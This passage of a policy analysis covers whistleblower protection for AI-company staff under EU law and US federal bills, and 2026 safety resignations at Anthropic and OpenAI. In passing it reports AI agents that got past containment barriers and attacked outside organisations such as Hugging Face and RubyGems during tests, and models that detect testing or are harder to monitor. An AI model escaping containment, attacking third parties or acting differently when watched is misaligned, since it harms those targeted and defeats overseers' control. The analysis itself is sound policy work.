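If Devin Kim's case reaches trial in California, he will have to show that his safety complaints probably contributed to his dismissal. Under European Union law, the employer has to show that it had other reasons for the dismissal. Since 2 August 2026 this rule has explicitly covered people who report breaches of the AI Act. In some circumstances it also covers people who go to the press.

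### How Article 87 works

The AI Act's whistleblower protection comes from an older law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive. Article 87 of the Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online guide (*Article 87*), is a single sentence that applies the directive "to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation".

Member states had until December 2021 to write the Directive's minimum standards into their own law. The Directive covers only breaches of EU law in certain areas, including product safety, consumer protection and data protection. The AI Act came later, so it wasn't on the list. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argued that the Act was itself a product safety law, so the Directive already applied. The European Commission, the EU's executive, was more cautious. It said that protection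 for reports of AI Act breaches would not be automatic until August 2026, according to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026).

The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the models' risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Koivula and Koch's guide to the two laws gives the example of an employee who reports that such a model has inadequate cybersecurity. Insiders could also check what companies tell the regulator, since an engineer who ran a model's tests would know if the declared results were false. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three non-profits complained that the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations and asked the EU to verify claims about computing power and test results.

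### Who can report, and what

The Directive protects anyone who learned of a breach through work, including contractors, suppliers, shareholders, board members, trainees, job applicants and former staff. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation over the report, and people who help the whistleblower. Helpers have to be individuals, so an organisation like AIWI gets no protection for its advice. The contracted tester who had no protection under California's laws would have it under the Directive.

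Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true and concerned a breach. They keep their protection even if an investigation later finds that nobody broke the law. The Directive also covers breaches that haven't happened yet but are very likely to, which would help someone whose complaints, like Kim's, were partly predictions. It treats attempts to get round the purpose of a law as breaches too.

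There are exceptions for some national security matters and for confidential communications with lawyers.

### Where a report can go

Companies with 50 or more employees must have an internal reporting channel run by impartial people. Employees can use it, report directly to a public authority, or do both at once.

| Route | Condition | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Company's internal channel | None | Acknowledgement within 7 days, feedback within 3 months |
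| National authority | None | Feedback within 3 months, or 6 in exceptional cases |
| European AI Office | None | Confirmation within 7 working days, a decision on whether the office can handle the case within 14, and feedback within 3 months, or 6 in exceptional cases |
| The public | One of the conditions below | None |

OpenAI's policy sets no such limit for safety concerns, but an employee in Europe whose concern also involved a breach of the AI Act could insist on an answer.

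### When people can go to the public

Few whistleblower laws recognise the public as a recipient, and California's list of recipients leaves it out. Article 15 of the Directive protects people who go public in any of three situations:

- They reported to an authority, whether or not they also told the company, and nobody took appropriate action within the deadline.
- They have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because it could cause irreversible damage.
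- They have reasonable grounds to believe that a report to an authority would lead to retaliation or would probably achieve little, because of something particular to the case. Examples are that someone might destroy the evidence or that the authority might be working with the company.

Reporting only to the company is not enough for the first situation. Koivula and Koch describe the requirement more loosely, as a report made "internally or externally", and an employee who relied on their wording could lose protection.

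Suppose an evaluator in Dublin learns that her company will release a model in two weeks with a filter that fails to block help with making pathogens. The first situation does not help her, because the authority has at least three months to reply. She could still go to the press if she reasonably believed that the release would break the AI Act and that the danger was imminent. Her case would be strongest if the company planned to publish the model's weights, since nobody can take those back. It would be weaker if the model stayed on the company's servers, where engineers could fix the filter after a few days, although someone might misuse the model before then.

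She might also argue that the regulator was too small to act. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). But Article 15 requires doubts about the authority to be based on "the particular circumstances of the case", so general pessimism about regulators probably wouldn't count.

Unlike the 2024 right-to-warn letter, the Directive sets a deadline, but it is less clear about what action is "appropriate". If an authority looks into a complaint for two months and wrongly concludes that the model is safe, the evaluator may have to guess whether a judge would call that appropriate, and she would find out only after going public. Member states have also implemented this part of the Directive differently, often with restrictions that make going public a last resort.

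### Burden of proof and confidentiality clauses

The Directive bans "any form of retaliation", including threats and attempts. If employees show in court that they made a report and suffered harm, the court presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to prove that it had justified grounds.

The burden of proof could decide a close case. If a California jury thought Kim's complaints were as likely as not to have contributed to his dismissal, he would lose, unless a presumption based on timing helped him. A European judge who was equally unsure should find for the employee.

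Cases in which the employer had mixed motives are harder to decide. In California, a company could still win if an employee's warnings led it to look for misconduct and it found some. Koivula and Koch say that a European employer must show that its action was unrelated to the report, which this company couldn't do. But a judge might decide that real misconduct was a justified ground for the action. Employees who win can get their jobs back with full back pay, and judges can order temporary measures while a case continues.

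According to a European Parliament summary, no agreement can waive a whistleblower's rights under the Directive, including an arbitration agreement. People who make a protected report are not liable for breaking a confidentiality clause or revealing a trade secret if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to expose the breach. OpenAI's old exit agreement could not have stopped a former employee in Paris from reporting a breach of EU law. It might still have stopped the same person from criticising a lawful decision, because the Directive protects reports about breaches and offers little to someone who simply thinks a company is reckless.

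The protection for equity is similarly narrow. Cancelling someone's vested units because of a report would be retaliation, but the Directive does not protect an employee who resigns and loses unvested shares, or whose shares fall in value after the news comes out.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, opened an online channel for insiders in November 2025. AIWI called it the first in the world that specialises in AI. Anyone with a professional connection to a developer can use it to report a suspected breach of the Act. AIWI quotes the Commission as also welcoming information about other activities that could endanger "fundamental rights, health, or public trust", so the office accepts reports on some subjects for which the Directive does not protect whistleblowers. The office refers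 cases outside its powers to national authorities.

The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people report anonymously in any EU language and attach documents. They can follow the case and answer questions through a secure inbox without giving a name, which is useful because anonymous letters often leave out information investigators need. The Commission's separate *AI Act Complaints Tool* is open to the general public but requires complainants to identify themselves.

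Three staff members receive reports from people who give their names, and they need the person's consent before sharing identifying information with anyone else. The Directive sets a similar standard for national authorities. eucrim's *Whistleblowing Directive Published* notes an exception when the law requires disclosure in an investigation or court case, though the authority must normally warn the whistleblower first. AIWI, which advised on the tool's policies, thought the protections looked strong but could not check them in practice.

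The Commission has published no figures on how many people have used the tool, and no public case is known to have begun there. Some insiders wanted such a channel, and one told AIWI that it would "help normalize and institutionalize whistleblowing". The tool's first nine months are a poor test of demand, because users had no guaranteed protection from retaliation until August. The AI Office also offers no rewards.

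### Dangers that break no EU law

The Directive's biggest weakness for AI safety is that it protects only reports about breaches. California protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger even if it breaks no law, while staff in the EU have to connect the danger to a rule. Many dangers would qualify, because the Act requires developers of the most advanced models to reduce serious risks, but it is less clear whether dangers that arise before a model is released would.

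Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development on models that are not yet on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Koivula and Koch therefore think it is unclear whether the Directive protects someone who reports a risk that arises only from a company's internal use of a model. This gap is serious because outsiders know least about unreleased models.

Lawyers disagree about how wide the exclusion is. The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic concern agents that attacked outside organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers think the Act does not cover testing. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who say that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

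An employee might not have to wait for the question to be settled, because the Directive requires only reasonable grounds. It would be hard to argue that an employee who shared the Commission's view lacked them.

### Uneven enforcement

All member states had adopted whistleblower laws by July 2025, but the Commission had not confirmed that these met the Directive's standards. In 2024 it had found that several states needed to improve their laws, including which breaches they covered and how they protected people from retaliation. Employees of the same company in Paris and Warsaw could therefore get different protection for the same report.

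Koivula and Koch, writing before August 2026, also noted that Ireland had not yet named an authority to receive reports about AI. This gap may matter more in Ireland than in most countries because Google and Meta have their European headquarters in Dublin. Other parts of the system have been late too. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article on the Chinese business news site Yicai, that by March, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their contact points for enforcing the AI Act.

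Employees can avoid some of these problems by reporting directly to the AI Office, but Koivula and Koch expected them to be best protected if they reported to a national authority, which can pass the case on. A dismissed employee would have to sue in a national court whichever body they had reported to.

### An employee in San Francisco

Most staff of the American developers work outside the EU. An engineer in San Francisco can still use the AI Office's tool if her company's models are on sale in the EU, because the Act applies to those models wherever the company trained them. Cross-border reports aren't unusual. AIWI notes that a fifth of the SEC's whistleblower awards in 2021 went to people outside the United States.

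Koivula and Koch say that whistleblowers are protected only if their working relationship falls under EU law, and that people outside the EU qualify if they have an EU employment contract. They also say that people based in the EU qualify even under a foreign contract, which seems inconsistent with the first condition. An engineer who works in San Francisco under a California contract would be unprotected on either test, and AIWI reaches the same conclusion. This isn't completely settled, because the Directive defines whistleblowers by how they got their information, and no known case has tested it on an American AI employee. But even a favourable reading would be hard to enforce, because the engineer would probably have to sue her employer in California.

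California law might not fill the gap. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects reports about breaches of federal, state or local law, not EU law. SB 53 doesn't list a foreign regulator among the people who can receive a report. The engineer's safest course might be to find a California rule that the company had also broken and report that to the state's Attorney General as well. AIWI suggests that some American insiders could get protection through the SEC if the company had misled its shareholders. For most of the people who know most about frontier models, the tool therefore offers secrecy and an expert reader, but no legal remedy if the secrecy fails.

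### Whether insiders prompted the Commission's inquiries

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Constantin reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and Stanciuc reports that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

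No public evidence shows that a whistleblower prompted any of this. The companies disclosed the main incidents themselves, and OpenAI also told the AI Office about the Hugging Face hack (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*). Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post. His account and the paper's may differ on the order of events, but in both the information came from OpenAI.

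Independent security researchers exposed another incident, in which OpenAI's agents targeted the software registry RubyGems in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv in September that OpenAI had not filed a formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Anyone at OpenAI who noticed the agents' behaviour in May could have told the AI Office through the tool, but would have had no guaranteed protection from retaliation.

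Insiders may have influenced the inquiries indirectly. Uuk reports that the Commission also asked the companies about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The Information's September article about Astra, a suspected leak, had covered the same subject, but the question could equally have come from the companies' own publications.

The lack of evidence also proves less here than it would elsewhere, because an office that kept its promise of confidentiality would not reveal that it had received a tip. The Commission could inform the public without exposing anyone by publishing how many reports it receives each year and how many led to a request for information.

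## Federal law in the United States and the bills before Congress

An engineer in San Francisco who reports to a European regulator may have no protection at home, and an engineer in Texas can't use SB 53. Sayidali and colleagues call state law patchy because most states protect only people who report a breach of the law. A federal law could cover AI staff in every state, but Congress hasn't passed one, so for now they depend on laws it wrote for other problems.

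### What federal law protects now

Congress has usually protected whistleblowers one industry at a time, as Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* notes. Food safety, money laundering and transport each have separate laws, according to *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*, an article by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers. An AI engineer who thinks a model is dangerous has to find an existing law that covers the concern.

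The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is often the most suitable law for staff at listed companies. It protects employees who report fraud against shareholders to a federal agency, to Congress or to a manager. The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that set up the SEC's rewards for whistleblowers, covers private companies too. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the act's ban on retaliation protects only people who have reported to the SEC. OpenAI is still private, so an employee who told only her manager that the company was misleading investors would probably have no claim under either law.

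A less familiar law protects employees of federal contractors who report waste or lawbreaking on government contracts, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Some AI developers sell to the government, so their employees may already have some protection when they warn about dangers that break no law. The extent of that protection could depend on whether the danger must arise from the contract, and no AI employee is known to have tested this in court.

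The Whistleblower Protection Act has given government employees similar protection for decades. A federal scientist whose tests show that a model is dangerous is therefore protected when reporting it, but a company tester who gets the same result may not be.

### What changes when a developer lists its shares

Sarbanes-Oxley has protected staff at SpaceX and Anthropic since the companies listed this year. An Anthropic researcher who reasonably thinks the company is deceiving investors about its safety tests can now tell her manager and claim federal protection. Before the listing, she would have had to go to the SEC for that protection.

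xAI's staff work for a subsidiary of SpaceX, which would once have been a problem. Two senators complained in 2010 that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary, according to Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries that year. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that it also protects employees of a listed company's contractors. Neither change helps Devin Kim, because xAI fired him before the listing.

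Sarbanes-Oxley covers a safety concern only if it involves fraud or a breach of the SEC's rules. If a company tells investors that it tests whether each of its models could help someone make biological weapons, and an engineer knows that it skipped the test for one of them, the law may cover her concern. But if the company has told investors that its models could contribute to a catastrophe, an engineer who has the same fear has no fraud to report. The law therefore helps worried employees less when their company is more candid about its risks.

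### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. According to LawAI, the row over OpenAI's exit agreements had helped convince lawmakers that they needed a new law.

The U.S. Senate text forbids an employer to punish someone for reporting any of the following:

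- a violation of federal law that is related to the development, deployment or use of AI, or that happens during it
- a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
- a lapse in security that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a model about as capable as the best of its time.

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, so it would protect the freelance tester whom SB 53 leaves out. It applies to any employer, including a hospital or bank that merely uses AI. Whistleblowers need only reasonably believe that the conduct falls into one of these groups. They can report to a regulator, the Attorney General, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, their supervisor, or a colleague who they reasonably believe can investigate or fix the problem.

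Leopold Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI fired him partly over a memo about its weak defences against foreign spies. Under the bill's clause on security, the memo could have counted as a report of a security lapse. But the bill requires internal reports to go to people who work for the company, and OpenAI might have argued that the board members who received the memo did not.

An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department hadn't made a final decision within 180 days, she could take the case to a jury in federal court. The burdens of proof would be much the same as in California.

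The bill gives people years to file a lawsuit, but a complaint to the Labor Department has to follow the procedure in an aviation law, which allows only 90 days. If courts applied that limit, an employee who spent four months looking for a lawyer could lose her claim.

An employee who won would get her job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, compensation and legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her claim into arbitration, so Kim's lawyers would not have had to worry about what he signed when he joined xAI.

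### An employee who foresees a model's escape

In a hypothetical case, an engineer tests the hacking skills of AI agents. In three of ten trial runs, the agents get past the barrier meant to keep them off the internet. The company plans a much larger test on Monday with the same barrier. The engineer thinks the agents could attack other companies' computers, but nobody has broken a law.

The clause on security lapses probably doesn't help her, because it concerns people acquiring the model, and a barrier that fails to contain agents may still prevent theft. She would have to rely on the clause about dangers.

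Courts have interpreted "substantial and specific danger" in cases brought by federal employees. Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after telling the Washington Post that short staffing was putting the public at risk. The appeals court that hears such cases considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. Chambers won her job back in 2011. Under the same test, the engineer has a good case because she can point to three failures, a date and a kind of victim. A colleague who warned that AI agents might escape some day would have a weak case. Unlike SB 53, the test sets no minimum number of deaths.

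The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" is a bigger problem. Gitau and colleagues found no precedent for it in federal whistleblower law and want Congress to delete it. They argue that it would make an employee prove both that there was a danger and that the company's response was inadequate, and would let the company defend itself by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one. They overstate the burden somewhat, because the engineer would only need to reasonably believe that the response was inadequate.

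But the wording could leave her unprotected when she first reports the problem. If she tells her manager about the barrier on Thursday and he fires her that afternoon, the company could argue that it had not had time to respond, so she had not reported a failure that the bill covers. She could reply that planning Monday's test with a faulty barrier was already a failure. It would be strange if the bill protected her only after the company had ignored her.

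The bill would protect her only if she also reports to the right recipient, such as a member of Congress. It would not cover a warning to METR or to the companies that the agents might attack, so someone who had foreseen the break-in at Hugging Face and warned the company would have had no protection.

### The defence bill and the House draft

S. 1792 went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee. According to the Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley, 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman to support it. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the bill and its House version, H.R. 3460, as "Introduced" in June 2026, and there has been no public sign of progress since.

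Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons also tried a faster route. They sought to attach their proposal to the annual defence authorisation bill, which nearly always passes and so attracts other proposals. The Congressional Record (2026) lists their amendment, SA 6115, on 24 June. Sayidali and colleagues describe its protections as nearly identical to those in S. 1792. The Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", meaning a senator could call it up later. Senators submitted more than 230 amendments that day, and most amendments of this kind never get a vote. Theirs also competed with other AI proposals, including an antitrust exemption reported by Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. By early December there was no public sign that the Senate had adopted the whistleblower amendment.

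On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. Its whistleblower section protects employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law on AI. The section omits the clause on substantial and specific dangers, even though Obernolte sponsored the House version of Grassley's bill, which includes it.

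| | S. 1792 | Grassley-Coons amendment | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors |
| Breaches of federal law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dangers that break no law | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately | Yes, in similar terms | No |
| Remedies | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal costs | Similar | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal costs |
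| Forced arbitration | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Effect on state AI laws | None stated | None known | Overrides laws on developing models for three years |
| Status in early December 2026 | In committee | Submitted, no known vote | Discussion draft |

The draft would help the engineer indirectly. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, large developers would have to write and follow a safety framework that covers internal use of their models. If the framework promised secure barriers, running Monday's test could break federal law and she could report it, but a vague framework would leave her without protection.

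Trahan's office presents the draft as raising leading state whistleblower laws to a national standard (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026)), but it could remove one protection in California. The draft would override state laws that specifically target the development of AI models, and a court might decide that these include SB 53's protection for safety staff. A Californian evaluator could then lose her protection for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. She would keep the state's general whistleblower law and gain double back pay, but neither would cover that report.

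House Speaker Mike Johnson supported the draft, but a House Democratic commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reported that many observers did not expect the draft to leave committee. The White House had been sceptical of strict requirements, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

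### The bills of late 2026

In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills in Congress in September. In December, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) identified three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three would override stronger state laws, whereas the June draft would.

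These bills could matter to whistleblowers even without mentioning retaliation, because S. 1792 would protect reports of any breach of federal AI law. If a company released a model without the approval Schiff wants to require, its staff would have a clear violation to report, and a government evaluator working on site would be an obvious person to tell.

The proposal most relevant to the engineer came from Representative Suhas Subramanyam, who asked after the Hugging Face break-in for the FRONTIER Act to include rules on containing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). If developers had a legal duty to contain models during tests, she could report a faulty barrier as a violation without having to argue about what counts as a substantial danger.

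The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but it has to go through the committees again.

### What advocates want to add

Sayidali and colleagues think S. 1792 is the strongest proposal so far, but they and Gitau want several changes. Karl Koch, one of Sayidali's co-authors, runs AIWI, so he is a campaigner as well as an analyst.

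The bill helps people only after they have spoken. It stops a company from using an NDA to defeat a whistleblower's claim, but the company can still ask staff to sign intimidating agreements. A March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that broad NDAs discourage reports even when no court would enforce them. Gitau and colleagues therefore want a ban on the agreements themselves, modelled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17.

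The bill also leaves out many of the people who test models. METR's staff and academics with free access to a model have no claim against the developer because it doesn't pay them. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone a company has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement. That would protect evaluators from losing access because of an unwelcome finding, though a court might struggle to decide whether a company had ended a voluntary arrangement as punishment or for ordinary reasons.

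Another gap is that the bill doesn't say whether back pay includes unvested equity, and courts disagree about whether it does. Self-reported figures that Gitau and colleagues cite put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If a court counted only cash, an engineer who was out of work for a year would get double her cash pay, about $557,000, which would only replace the cash and equity she had lost. If the court included equity, she would get about $1.1 million. A sentence in the bill could settle the question.

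Many AI researchers in the United States hold visas that depend on their employer. Someone on the common H-1B visa who loses her job usually has at most 60 days to find a new sponsor, change her status or leave. Under S. 1792 she might wait 180 days before she could go to court. Gitau and colleagues propose letting whistleblowers stay and work for up to two years, with renewals while a complaint is pending. This seems one of the most useful changes on their list, because double back pay is poor compensation for having to leave the country.

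They also want to protect people who go public when official channels have failed or the danger is imminent, much as European law does. They ask for protection for people who refuse to break the law, a presumption of retaliation within 90 days of a report, and fines of up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $500 million per violation, whereas California can impose $10,000 and S. 1792 contains no fines.

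The complaint that whistleblowers would get relief only after winning looks weaker, because the aviation procedure already lets the Labor Department order an employer to reinstate a worker while the case continues. However, courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce such orders.

### The case against broad protection

S. 1792 addresses companies' concern about trade secrets mainly by limiting who can receive a report, and the permitted recipients don't include competitors or journalists. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* argues that the bill protects more people and more kinds of disclosure than California's law while safeguarding employers' legitimate interests.

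S. 1792 is less clear about reports that reveal trade secrets. It protects only a "lawful act". A 2016 federal law lets people reveal trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. But if an engineer gave Congress trade secrets about a danger that breaks no law, the employer could argue that the disclosure was unlawful and therefore unprotected. Congress could fix this by extending the 2016 immunity to reports about dangers.

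National security is a better reason for caution. A report that a company's defences are weak could be very useful to a thief, and the bill lets an employee send it to any of the 535 senators and representatives, whose offices vary in how well they guard secrets. But the bill also covers reports of threats to national security, and a company that is careless with its models may be a bigger risk than a congressional office. Requiring especially sensitive details to go through a secure channel would reduce the danger while still letting employees report them.

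Employers can also reasonably worry about weak or tactical claims. An engineer who expects to lose his job for poor work could report a mild safety concern, and the company would then need clear and convincing evidence to justify the dismissal. The presumption of retaliation that advocates want would make this tactic more attractive. Under the aviation procedure, the Labor Department can make someone who complains in bad faith pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees, which wouldn't deter many people at an AI company.

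Still, a tactical complaint succeeds only if the employee reasonably believed in the danger and the company's evidence is poor. Early Sarbanes-Oxley cases suggest that officials can dismiss a great many complaints, including some they should not have. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes such laws as a small burden on industry. That is probably right for large developers, which already keep detailed personnel records, but it may be less true of the small businesses that S. 1792 would cover simply because they use AI.

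### Paying for reports

None of these bills is known to offer whistleblowers a reward. Beri and Baker propose an office for the whole AI industry that would receive and investigate tips and pay whistleblowers a share of any resulting penalty. They start from the SEC's range of 10 to 30 per cent, and would go higher unless the penalties were very large, because AI staff may give up lucrative careers. A reward should always be smaller than the penalty, because otherwise a company and an employee could agree to break a rule, report it, pay the fine and split the profit.

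The office would accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or a website, and could advise people unsure whether they had good grounds to report. Beri and Baker suggest it might exclude auditors, who already have reasons to look for wrongdoing. They also warn that a very generous scheme might make companies resist other rules, such as audits, so legislators may do better to expand it gradually.

But because the award is a share of the penalty, the engineer with the faulty barrier would get no reward for preventing a serious attack if the company hadn't broken a rule. Even where a rule exists, the award may be too small. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million, so an award of 10 to 30 per cent would be $100,000 to $300,000. Under the Great American AI Act draft, fines could reach $1 million a day, so a breach that lasted 30 days could bring an award of $3 million to $9 million. By comparison,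 Anthropic's employees had an average of about $16 million in unvested stock when the company listed.

An office that rewards whistleblowers could start with rules that already carry penalties. Beri and Baker mention the export controls on advanced chips, which smugglers have broken to supply China. Rewards for reporting those violations would do little for safety testers, because smuggling mostly involves people who buy, sell and ship chips.

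Congress could instead pay fixed sums from public money for warnings that led a company or regulator to fix a serious problem. Without a court finding or a fine to go by, somebody would have to decide which warnings had mattered, and companies would have an incentive to claim that they had been about to fix the problem anyway.

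## What became public in 2026, and by which route

The case for the bills before Congress depends on insiders having something important to tell. The events of 2026 offer a rough test of this, because the public learned a lot about frontier developers that year, some of it from insiders and the rest from company announcements, outside assessors, news reports and a stock-market filing.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

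On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic and was quitting the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives who play this down in the press admit their fear in private. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

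In an interview for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), Coxon said he feared that Anthropic would compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he had not seen it do so. He feared this because a company under pressure to race might "skip steps in the oversight process". He didn't accuse Anthropic of breaking a rule or hiding a test result.

This seems to conflict with his claim that Anthropic isn't acting responsibly. But Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon never called the companies' safety work fake. He thought it was inadequate for the pressure they were under and that private companies shouldn't make such a decision alone. An inspector who read every file at Anthropic couldn't confirm or refute his view, because it is a judgement about which risks a company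 may take.

The facts he gave were easier to check, but few of them were new. He told Mills that models can now detect when someone is testing them, which Anthropic had reported a year earlier in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even the length of his time at Anthropic was disputed. He said he had been there for four months, but *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal blog, cites a news report that he joined in July and critics who put his time there at six weeks. Anthropic could easily settle this, but the answer would have little bearing on his argument.

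His claim about what colleagues privately believe was more useful because they could confirm it, and some did. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones, according to *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

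The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic had already acknowledged the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023, when both signed a public statement that ranked it with pandemics and nuclear war. It was new for a serving head of alignment to say so bluntly that his employer had no plan and was not clearly on track to find one. Hubinger's statement is better evidence than Coxon's in one respect, because he still worked at the company and was contradicting the impression it would presumably want to give when it was about to list its shares.

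On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", as paddo reports. But Coxon had written that a solution might need a temporary ban on making models more capable, while Amodei wrote that slowing down did not mean halting training. It's hard to know how much Coxon influenced Amodei's essay, because more than a thousand AI employees had already asked for ways to slow development in July, and Anthropic had officially endorsed their letter.

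Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon had left the public anxious without explaining what anyone should do. That is a little unfair, since Coxon suggested a ban, but an ordinary reader couldn't do much with that suggestion. Coxon also told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Michael Parekh's newsletter, that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". This forecast would be hard to test despite its date, because people who already count the break-in at Hugging Face as a loss of control will say it has come true, while others will require something much worse before they agree.

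### David Robinson's departure from OpenAI

On 3 October the Atlantic published an essay by David Robinson, who had resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that he had led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. Much of what outsiders knew about OpenAI's safety tests had therefore come from reports he oversaw.

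Robinson argued that OpenAI works by trial and error, releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He said this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" and thought the failures were growing as the models became more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning stop one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He blamed OpenAI's culture more than any missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

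Outsiders can check Robinson's job, count the launches and read about his main example, the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had disclosed in the summer, but they can't check whether the pace left too little time for care. He was in a good position to judge, because he would have known how long each report took and what the company left out. A list of those omissions would have been more useful to the public than the comparison with nuclear plants, though his duty of confidentiality may have kept him from publishing one.

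Until he left, readers of the 12 reports could reasonably have assumed that the person in charge of them was satisfied with the company's caution. He evidently wasn't, at least by the end. The reports may still be accurate, but a careful reader should now give less weight to their reassuring conclusions and more to the test results.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. That week it also shelved the launch of a version of its Astra model that had failed the company's safety tests. The decision is evidence against the view that OpenAI launches whatever it has, but it also fits Robinson's account of a company that plans the launch first and finds the problem late.

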